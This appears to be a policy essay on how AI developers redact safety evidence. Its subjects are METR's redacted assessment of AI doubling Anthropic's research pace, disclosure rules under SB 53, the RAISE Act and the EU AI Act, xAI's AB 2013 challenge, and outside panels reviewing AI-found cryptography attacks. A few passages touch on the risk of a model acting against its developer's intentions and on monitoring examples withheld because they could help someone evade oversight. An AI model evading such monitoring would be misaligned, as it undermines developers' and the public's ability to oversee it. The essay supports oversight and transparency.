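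Still, an estimate that could be as low as 1.1 under a reasonable change of method can't by itself establish that progress has doubled. METR also relied on evidence it was not free to publish. It acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both quite uncertain how to combine it. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the question, but it is most important for more people to examine evidence when experts can interpret it in several ways.

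### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80% of it. It called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025.

METR was confident in ruling out one rival explanation for the speedup, that Anthropic had begun to increase its training computing power faster. Hiring is harder to dismiss, since one researcher told METR it was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic certainly had the money to hire. Its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- or fourfold at OpenAI, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*.

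According to Brinsa, another researcher said that programming a single idea used to take up to two days, so staff left some experiments undone, but that with AI's help they tested far more ideas. In informal Slack polls, staff voted with emoji on how much Anthropic's best internal model sped them up, and the average answer was about 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which seems right because a person who writes code 12 times faster may still wait a week for a training run to finish.

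In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used only the public report to calculate how much faster the researchers would have to be if AI had doubled the pace of progress. She did not take part in her METR colleagues' assessment or see the unredacted text.

Cotra's calculation starts from effective computing power, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose each used to grow fourfold a year, so that effective computing power grew 16-fold. If progress doubles in speed, two years of the old growth happen in one, and effective computing power grows 256-fold (16 × 16). If training computing power still grows only fourfold, the algorithms must become 64 times as efficient that year (256 ÷ 4). Since 64 is 4 × 4 × 4, they are improving at three times their old rate. Her own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which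 she widens to between 2 and 3 because the speedup and AI's share in it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In the simple economic model that Cotra uses, labour and experiments matter equally, and the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{computing power for experiments}}.$$

With no extra computing power for experiments, doubling the rate of research takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra suggests that researchers may now need to be about 10 times as productive.

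That is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but both numbers are very rough. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the doubling, so we can use it to estimate how large AI's effect on researchers would need to be, but not to determine whether AI or hiring was responsible. Cotra writes that METR's reasons for attributing the doubling to AI are among the redacted passages.

### What Anthropic removed

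METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic had asked it to remove key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These redactions affected METR's three main findings roughly as follows.

| Finding | What readers can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has about doubled | AECI estimates and their ranges | Intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
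| AI causes perhaps 80% of the speedup | Remarks by staff, informal polls | Most of METR's reasons for the figure |
| Nothing obvious prevents further acceleration | The conclusion | Details of the bottlenecks and forecasts for future models |

Without METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, readers lose a check on the AECI. In the example above, algorithms had to improve three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. If METR's estimates were close to that, they would support the doubling with evidence that depends less on the choice of benchmarks. If they showed algorithms improving only 1.5 times as fast, the AECI would have exaggerated the change. Effective computing power would grow 32-fold a year instead of 256-fold, and overall progress would be only 1.25 times its old rate.

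METR saw the estimates and still concluded that progress had about doubled, so the estimates presumably didn't badly contradict that conclusion. But a reader can't tell whether they strongly supported it or were merely consistent with it.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But McCandlish argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

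This is a good argument for withholding some of the missing material. A rival could use a breakdown of progress by training stage to decide where to put its researchers, and a list of what slows Anthropic down to decide which problems to solve first. The argument is also consistent with what Anthropic let METR publish. Other companies may well be alarmed to learn that a competitor's progress has doubled, but they don't learn how to do the same.

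The argument for redaction is weaker when applied to a single rounded figure. Anyone who believes the published doubling can use Cotra's calculation to infer that Anthropic's algorithms must be improving two or three times as fast as before. Anthropic could therefore have let METR publish the overall ratio and kept the breakdown secret. This would have given readers a second test of the main finding, and made rivals only a little more confident of something they could already guess.

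The redacted discussion of bottlenecks is probably the greatest loss for policymakers. If nothing slows the process down, faster research could produce better models that speed up research again. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent this, and regrets that the supporting analysis is missing. But Anthropic's case for secrecy is also strongest here, so better redactions would not have removed the conflict between secrecy and transparency.

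METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". In 2025, when Anthropic redacted parts of its sabotage report, METR told readers which redactions it thought reasonable. This time METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and noted that its own willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. The public text contains little that could change the minds of readers who share Gyges's doubts about METR's independence.

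Even with most of the best evidence missing, the assessment gave outsiders new information. METR's estimate was well above the speedup that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who follows these questions closely, had worked out from public information. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic itself had estimated at least 1.5 times in a system card about six weeks before METR's report.

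### Two versions of a risk report

The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, said that AI made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the private text added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

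METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

Anthropic's sentence accurately reported its central estimate. But the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these measurements, and a reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined a speedup of 1.4. It is hard to see what competitive harm Anthropic avoided by leaving out the admission that it might already have passed 2.

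The number mattered because Anthropic's own safety policy uses it. Cotra explains that the policy's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automation by AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold. In a share prospectus that week, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it.

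Readers also needed to know what Anthropic was comparing its speed with. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) treats the August claim as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, while the threshold is based on a comparison with the company's past speed. The two comparisons can give different results. On METR's October figures, progress is twice its earlier rate and would be about 1.2 times that rate without AI, so AI would be making progress only about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

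METR found a similar difference between the public and private versions of another part of the August report, on the risk that a model might act against its developer's intentions. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed in October that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

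There may be good reason to withhold such examples, since they could help someone evade the monitoring, but their absence made Anthropic's defences look better than they were. So in both parts of the report, the private version was less reassuring than the public one. Two cases from one company don't prove a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that missing evidence would leave a conclusion unchanged on average.

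Anthropic could have redacted METR's remarks about the private wording and the withheld examples, but it let both appear. So readers know which way the evidence would have shifted their views, even though they can't see it. This is a benefit of having an outsider read the full text.

### The request from Parliament

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full assessment and the basis of the redactions. White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered the findings serious, but could not give the committee the complete report or the missing information. She also said the company would continue to assess the trade-off.

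Byrne replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. That deadline had not passed as of 5 December.

Byrne's best argument is that Anthropic itself calls the findings serious and accepts that others can hardly verify them, so MPs who may have to decide how to regulate this research must either trust METR or ignore it. He also wrote that the refusal reinforced concerns that companies put competition with their peers ahead of public safety. The letter he was answering does not fully support that charge, because a company that sincerely feared speeding up its rivals would also be acting for safety. But White also cited commercial sensitivity, and she did not explain how a confidential reading by MPs would cause either harm.

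The best argument for refusing, which her letter did not make, is that Anthropic can't take a secret back once it is out, and every new reader adds some risk of a leak. Anthropic can sue an evaluator that breaks a confidentiality agreement and end its access, but parliamentary privilege would protect an MP from a lawsuit for reading a redacted passage aloud in the Commons. The committee's staff and any technical advisers would probably need to see the material too, and a copy on Parliament's computers would give hackers another place to steal it from. Other legislatures could then ask for the same access.

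A confidential copy would therefore solve the problem of publication, but it could still leak. Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting a few members and an adviser read the report in a supervised room, without keeping a copy. They could still repeat what they remembered, but the headline findings are already public, and a table of technical measurements is much harder to memorize. The public would still not see the evidence, but it would hear from a second group of readers, who, unlike METR, do not need Anthropic's goodwill to do their work.

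## Laws that require disclosure and allow redaction

No law required Anthropic to publish METR's assessment, so the two organizations agreed on what readers would see. Legislators have started to set the rules for some other safety disclosures. The European Union's AI Act has covered developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. Each law requires developers to publish certain information but lets them withhold part of it. The laws differ most in how much government officials can read.

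### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Its heavier duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law requires large developers to publish two documents (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The law requires two documents from the company. The first is a framework that explains how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and how it responds if so. The second is a transparency report, due whenever the company releases a new or substantially changed model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information meets the reporting requirement. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that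 kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than a billion dollars of damage, after a model does something such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

SB 53 lets a developer redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. These grounds cover secrecy for commercial reasons and secrecy to prevent misuse. The law doesn't mention acceleration, so a developer that wants to withhold a method because it would speed up the whole field has to call the method a trade secret or argue that the speedup endangers the public.

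The developer must describe and justify its redactions in the published document, as far as the reasons for them allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law doesn't set how specific the description has to be. Readers would learn a good deal from "We removed a paragraph on filtering biology data because it would help someone undo the filter," but almost nothing from "We removed confidential technical information."

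A bigger weakness is that SB 53 requires only summaries of the risk assessments in the transparency report. A company that writes a short summary and leaves out the awkward details hasn't redacted anything, so it doesn't have to justify the omissions. SB 53 does forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a summary that omitted too much, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

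California officials also receive some information in confidence. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone's life is in imminent danger. The public can't obtain these filings through a records request. The Legislature justified this exemption by citing the danger to public safety, and did not mention competition in that passage.

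Officials may pass incident reports on to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government after strongly considering the risk to trade secrets and security. California's lawmakers can therefore legally receive some confidential material, which is roughly the access the Commons committee wanted from Anthropic. The clause doesn't mention the summaries about internal use, which are the filings most likely to cover the pace of research.

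According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill removed the internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires the same public documents as SB 53 and copies its redaction rule almost word for word. It has the same permitted grounds, the same duty to describe and justify each cut, and the same five-year retention period.

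New York's officials have somewhat more power than California's. Developers report to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, and they have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. A company needs the office's agreement to file its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. The office can share those summaries and incident reports with other government bodies. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

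The office may also consider new reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The Act gives sending frameworks to the office as an example. A future rule could perhaps require developers to send the unredacted versions, which neither state requires now.

Federal law could also change who sees incident reports. California and New York may both accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of their own. California might then no longer receive the reports, but New York would still require a copy.

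### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act gives regulators more information about general-purpose models than it gives the public. Developers must keep technical documentation on each model and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The documentation covers the model's architecture, number of parameters, training process and computing power. Companies that build products on the model get a smaller set of information. The public gets a summary of the training data, based on a template that asks for the main sources but only a broad range for the amount of data.

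The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risk and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they are meeting these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

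A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report sets out the risks, the test results and the safeguards, and the company can redact it only where national security law requires. The company also agrees to publish a summarised version, but only if and as far as this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may remove anything from that version that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

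Under Article 78 of the Act, officials must protect the trade secrets and confidential business information they receive, including source code. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary for their task, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Anyone else who helps apply the Act, such as an outside expert, has the same duty of confidentiality. The Act makes an exception for cases listed in the EU's trade secrets directive, such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest.

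### Two facts under three laws

Suppose a developer trains a model using $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations and finds in testing that without safeguards the model would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The developer then adds safeguards and releases the model.

| Law | Who learns the size of the training run | Who learns the test result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only the company, unless it volunteers the figure | The public gets a summary, with any redactions; the company keeps the full result |
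| RAISE Act | The same, unless the new office adds a requirement | The same |
| EU Act and Code | The AI Office, on request | The AI Office gets the full report; the public may get a summary |

California and New York require the company to tell the public something about the pathogen test but nothing about the size of the training run, beyond what readers can infer from the $10^{26}$ threshold. This is odd, because the size is mainly a commercial secret, while details of the test could help an attacker a great deal. It is still defensible, because the test result is much better evidence of the danger. But neither state gives its officials special access to either fact, even though they are neither rivals nor attackers.

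If the developer kept the model for its own staff, the public would probably learn nothing from these laws. Both states require a transparency report only when a developer makes the model available to third parties, not counting access mainly for evaluation. State officials would get a summary of any assessment the developer made of the risks from internal use. The EU Code's Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market.

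These rules would also reveal little about the pace of research inside a company, the subject of METR's assessment. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what developers should disclose about internal use. The Code does call for a description of the model's use, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", but a sentence or two might be enough. Charnock and colleagues suggest much more specific questions, such as how long models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A regulator that received answers every three months could see whether human control was shrinking.

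Regulators have had little time to enforce these laws. Under the EU Act, the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began, and the RAISE Act is not yet in force. California's attorney general has been able to sue under SB 53 since January 2026, but the law gives outsiders no count of incident reports before the state's first anonymous, aggregated summary, due on 1 January 2027.

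### xAI's case against AB 2013

AB 2013, the training data law that xAI is challenging, has no redaction clause. It protects secrets only by requiring no more than a "high-level" summary. The summary must cover 12 topics, such as who owns the datasets, how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and how and why the developer cleaned them. The law applies to companies of any size and to systems released since January 2022, as Popular AI explains.

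The day after it sued, xAI posted its own limited summary. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that this helped xAI establish its right to sue. The company had partly complied, did not want to disclose more, and could not get the state to rule out action against it.

xAI's property claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, under which the government can't take private property for public use without paying for it. The company argues that facts about its datasets are trade secrets, that trade secrets are property, and that publication would destroy their value. The second step is well established. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court accepted that a pesticide maker's confidential test data could be property. But it found no taking where the company had submitted data knowing that officials might disclose it, in return for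 permission to sell its product. The company had a stronger claim for data it had submitted while the law promised confidentiality.

By that reasoning, a developer that releases a model in California today knows the conditions, but one that released a model in 2022 did not, because AB 2013 became law only in September 2024. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* identifies this retroactive reach as an issue to watch. California never promised AI developers confidentiality, which helps the state, but xAI had also never handed over its secrets in exchange for anything.

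Judge Bernal did not have to resolve this question because xAI's complaint was too abstract to show that it had a secret that could be taken. PPC Land notes that xAI even conceded in the complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use".

xAI's speech claim came closer to succeeding. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it, and the outcome depends heavily on which test a court uses. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would need a compelling interest and a law tightly fitted to it. Courts are more lenient with commercial speech. There the state needs only a substantial interest, and a law that directly advances it without going further than necessary.

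California has responded to xAI's challenge by arguing that AB 2013 requires only "factual and commercial information" and no trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). On appeal, the state added that xAI still hadn't named a specific secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports a relaxed test for laws that give people accurate information about products.

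Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between models. He doubted xAI's argument that no consumer could learn anything useful from them. But he had too little evidence to decide whether AB 2013 requires more than necessary, so xAI still had some chance of winning later. He also rejected, for now, a claim that the law is too vague. xAI had objected that the law doesn't define "dataset", but xAI used the word throughout its own complaint.

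In its appeal, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. That is plausible for a named archive that a competitor had overlooked, but much less so for a phrase like "public internet data", which is about as much as xAI's own summary discloses. AB 2013's open-ended list of topics is a harder problem for California. At the hearing in November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends.

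Bernal has paused the main case while the appeals court decides whether to suspend the law temporarily, and developers must comply in the meantime. AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. The state would probably enforce it through a general law against unfair competition, and its justice department has asked for money to enforce it. Sokhansanj wrote in January 2026 that AB 2013 had not yet been enforced.

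The case has some bearing on safety too. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from a campaign group that backs the state, argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. It adds that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done this without openness about data. AB 2013 helps only a little, because a developer might report that it had removed hazardous biology papers and readers would still have no way to check how thoroughly.

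### Who checks that a trade secret is real?

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the company first decides what to redact, and its decision may often be final. It doesn't have to send the unredacted document to anyone. An attorney general can sue over a document that breaks the law, but would need some reason to suspect the redaction, and may have only the company's own description of it to go by.

SB 53 gives developers a large advantage that xAI lacked when it tried to block AB 2013. xAI had to persuade a judge that its datasets contained secrets, and it failed because its claims were too general. A developer with an equally general claim under SB 53 can redact the passage, add a sentence of explanation and wait for somebody to object. The law still requires the redaction to be necessary, but nobody checks this unless the state acts.

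California's fines are also small. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. A company that thought a passage was worth $50 million to its rivals would have little financial reason to publish it, though it might still fear an embarrassing lawsuit. The EU can fine a developer more, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

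Both states considered requiring outside audits. A California State Assembly analysis describes a version of SB 53 that would have required yearly audits from 2030 to check whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The final law does not require them, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York also dropped its audit requirement. Auditors might not have ruled on trade secrets, but they would probably have read enough of the full documents to notice a bad redaction.

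California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that they reasonably believe the company has broken the law. An employee who knew that a "trade secret" was really an embarrassing test result could report it under this protection. But SB 53 would not protect an employee for taking the same concern to an outside evaluator such as METR. The final RAISE Act omits whistleblower protections.

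The EU's AI Office is in a better position, because it can compare a signatory's full Model Report with the public summary. It could ask the company to restore a passage that the company had cut without good reason. But Article 78 would generally stop an official from publishing the passage over the company's objection, so the public would depend on the Office's willingness to press the company to restore it.

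### Secrecy and the incentive to invest

Legal scholars have criticised this sort of deference for years. Charles Graves and Sonia Katyal, whom Cofone and Strandburg quote, observed in 2021 that companies had learned to label "sensitive or embarrassing information" as a trade secret to stall calls for disclosure. Trade secret law exists to help innovators profit from their creations, so a company's wish to hide an embarrassing result isn't enough to justify protecting it.

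Cofone and Strandburg argue that people who build systems that make decisions about others are, to some degree, agents of the public, but also have interests of their own. Since secrecy can hide either a valuable method or a bad decision, they don't think companies should choose what to disclose. They would start with information that reveals little about the method, such as a system's error rates for different groups of people. If those rates looked bad, the company would have to explain them or disclose more. This is easier for a hiring algorithm than for a frontier model, because nobody can count a model's errors about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

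The main objection to forced disclosure is that it weakens the incentive to invest. Suppose a company expects a new way of cleaning data to cost $100 million to develop and to bring in $150 million before rivals work it out. If it has to publish the method and loses half of that income, it earns only $75 million, and the investment isn't worth making. Cofone and Strandburg accept that exposing trade secrets can weaken this incentive, though disclosure also lets other companies build on the idea.

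In this example, the investment is still profitable as long as disclosure removes less than a third of the income. Disclosing a complete recipe might well remove more than that. Disclosing that the company filters its data for hazardous biology almost certainly wouldn't, because rivals would still have to work out how to do it. The incentive argument therefore supports redacting a method much more strongly than redacting a test result, which would show rivals how capable or dangerous a model is but not how to build it.

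Disclosure laws can also affect a developer's suppliers. Martinez, in a law review note on SB 53, points out that developers often license confidential information from other companies and promise not to reveal it. She adds that the right to redact covers only published documents, so a developer may have to break such a promise when it reports to the state. If suppliers became reluctant to share information, models across the industry might get worse. But the state asks mainly for summaries and short incident reports, which a developer can usually write without revealing a supplier's secrets, and removing the right to redact published documents would make the problem worse. The ban on redactions in private filings also helps regulators, because a company can't withhold a passage from them by citing a trade secret.

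## Independent advisers on disclosure: trials and proposals

Under the California and New York laws, often nobody outside the company checks whether a redaction was necessary. An independent adviser could do that, preferably before publication. OpenAI promised in 2023 to consult such advisers about GPT-4, but there is no public record that it did. Companies have since tried something similar at least twice, and researchers have proposed more permanent arrangements.

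Advising on disclosure is a different job from judging how dangerous a model is. Suppose a developer finds that its model correctly answers 70% of a set of questions about growing viruses. An evaluator judges whether the questions are good and how much a model with that score would help someone trying to make a weapon. An adviser considers who would gain from reading the score, the questions or the model's answers. She might recommend publishing the score, which is of little use to an attacker, and giving the questions only to other developers. To decide this, she needs to know what rivals and attackers already know, which an expert in virology or machine learning may not.

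A reviewer's judgement of a model's risk is also separate from their judgement of what should be disclosed. They could think a model harmless and still agree that its training recipe should stay secret, or think it very dangerous and want the public to see all the evidence. In 2025, METR commented on both Anthropic's sabotage report and the cuts to it, but companies usually ask outsiders only about the risk.

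### The gpt-oss review

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with public weights since GPT-2. A developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, and anyone can fine-tune them to remove the safeguards. OpenAI therefore tried to estimate the worst a skilled attacker could do. It fine-tuned the larger model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, then compared it with o3, one of its closed models. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger threshold in both fields.

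Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside parties to review this method: METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. According to the model card, they read a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the fine-tuning data and test set-up, and had an hour to question the paper's authors. OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent.

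Most recommendations concerned the tests. For example, OpenAI added training data on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures and wrote a new test of that skill with questions the model could not have seen. It turned down a proposal to use stronger software around the model in every test because it expected little gain from rerunning them all. A few recommendations concerned disclosure. OpenAI agreed to spell out its assumptions about attackers with small budgets, to say who the human experts in its comparisons were, and to report more about how often the model refused to answer.

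The model card doesn't indicate that OpenAI asked the reviewers whether the public should also see the unpublished details, or whether it should release the weights at all. The review was therefore mostly an evaluation of risk, with some advice on clear reporting. But OpenAI set a good example by listing the main recommendations it rejected and explaining why. Readers can assess how it responded to the reviewers, which they can't do for any advice it received about GPT-4.

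### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

The second trial came closer to advice on disclosure. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The most prominent result was a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice used in two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Several members of a new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), had received the results on 16 November.

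Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026) gives Ethereum Foundation researcher Justin Drake's account of the panel's origins. Giacomo Fenzi and Alessandro Chiesa, of the Swiss university EPFL, founded the initiative to coordinate AI companies, academics and NIST, the US standards agency. About 20 specialists met at MIT, and Anthropic then sent out a package of roughly 26 results.

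Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported that Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee, publicly announced the panel and then had to explain that it was "not an Anthropic group". The panel listed 21 members, all serving in a personal capacity. Its website didn't explain how it would choose cases or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority.

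CIRG says it advises on "how to disclose a break", communicating with the people affected and planning for resilience. This is very close to the role OpenAI described in 2023. But CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day as the papers, deals almost entirely with the consequences of the attack. The panel found that the attack needs vastly more computation than the best attacks already known, and it advised organisations to keep switching to the new standards. It gave no public view on whether, when or in how much detail Anthropic should have published the attack. Members may have advised Anthropic on this privately, in which case outsiders can't tell what they recommended or whether Anthropic listened.

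In its one general request about disclosure, CIRG urged AI companies to share "what they tried, which systems resisted attack", and how much effort they had spent on each. A failed attack by a very capable model is evidence that a system is strong, but a company has little commercial reason to write up its failures.

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had handled a smaller case without a panel. The case was an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that had survived two rounds of expert review. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and coordinated the public release with them, and the designers withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the attack became public. The designers could check the mathematics better than anyone, and since nobody was using HAWK yet, there were few other people to consult. ML-KEM already protects about 70% of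 the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare, so how Anthropic disclosed an attack on it mattered to many more people.

### The leak

The panel's review did not stay secret. Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers who had heard about the result, posted a hash of the main paper's title so he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* that someone then used two AI models to recover the title, "basically just by guessing every plausible thing it could be".

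Outsiders can uncover a hashed text without breaking the hash function if they can guess the text, because anyone can hash their guesses and look for a match. A developer that committed to a single number by publishing its hash would have this problem. If the number lies between 1.0 and 10.0 and has one decimal place, there are only 91 possible values, and a computer can try them all in an instant. Anthropic's ledger of software flaws is much safer because its hashes cover whole write-ups. To protect a short text, its owner needs to add a long random string before hashing and later reveal the string with the text.

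Drake blames the leaks on an overly large review circle and its use of Slack, an ordinary office messaging service, rather than on ill will. Rumours had been building for two weeks when Anthropic published. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, notes that they included false claims that RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, had been broken. Meanwhile, Anthropic moved publication from 25 to 27 November, and then to the 30th. Aaronson wrote that, with no imminent threat, he didn't understand why the company hadn't simply released the paper once the rumours started.

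His point is fair for the final few days. The earlier delay was useful because it gave the panel time to estimate the cost of the attack, and that estimate let outside experts reassure people on the day of publication. Once false rumours were spreading, each further day of secrecy protected very little and left people worrying needlessly about RSA.

### Advice from officials

Days later, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed a more serious matter in much less detail. They said that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some cryptography while testing unreleased models, but they named no algorithm. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), they had consulted US officials "on what to disclose and when", and they will not publish their methods.

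In this case, the outsiders who advised companies on disclosure were government officials, and nobody has published their advice. Officials also have their own interests. The National Security Agency (NSA), which joined the public warning about these discoveries, protects American communications but also spies on foreign ones, so it could gain from a flaw that stays secret.

Keeping the methods secret is easy to justify even though the companies see no immediate threat to the public, because the flaws affect cryptography now in use and organisations need time to replace it. But the public warnings were confusing. Speaking for itself, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", but in a joint statement with two other agencies it found no immediate and widespread threat. An independent panel with access to the findings could have explained how the two fit together without revealing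 the flaws. The companies did disclose that they both now plan to finish their own move to quantum-resistant encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Other organisations can copy that timetable without knowing what the companies found.

### Proposals

In May 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by large technology companies, made six recommendations about publication. It asked researchers to describe the possible harms of their work in their papers and to treat such discussion as normal. It asked heads of laboratories to review harms early enough to change the project, and to commend staff who identified them. It asked conferences and journals to consider harms in ordinary peer review, and to set up a separate review for papers that raised particular concern.

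That separate review is the part that resembles independent advice on disclosure. It works only if developers submit their papers to an outside body, but frontier developers publish most of their safety documents on their own websites, where no journal editor can ask for missing details such as the size of OpenAI's GPT-4.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles that journals, funders and laboratories could apply. The code includes a four-level disclosure ladder, meant to reconcile transparency with protecting commercial secrets and dangerous information, and a procedure for deciding whether information is too hazardous to release. Navaie also checked ten published papers on AI alignment for signs of good practice. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim, though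 with so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations properly, so researchers seem willing to admit weaknesses even when they cite no outside checks of their work.

A journal or funder could enforce such a code on academics who need publications and grants, but companies need neither. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem because the first laboratory to adopt the code takes on its burdens while its rivals carry on as before.

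In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that many details relevant to safety are "legitimately confidential" and that readers would need expert help to interpret them anyway. They therefore propose that auditors read the confidential material and publish conclusions others can rely on. Each audit would state one of four AI Assurance Levels, depending on how much the auditors had to take on trust.

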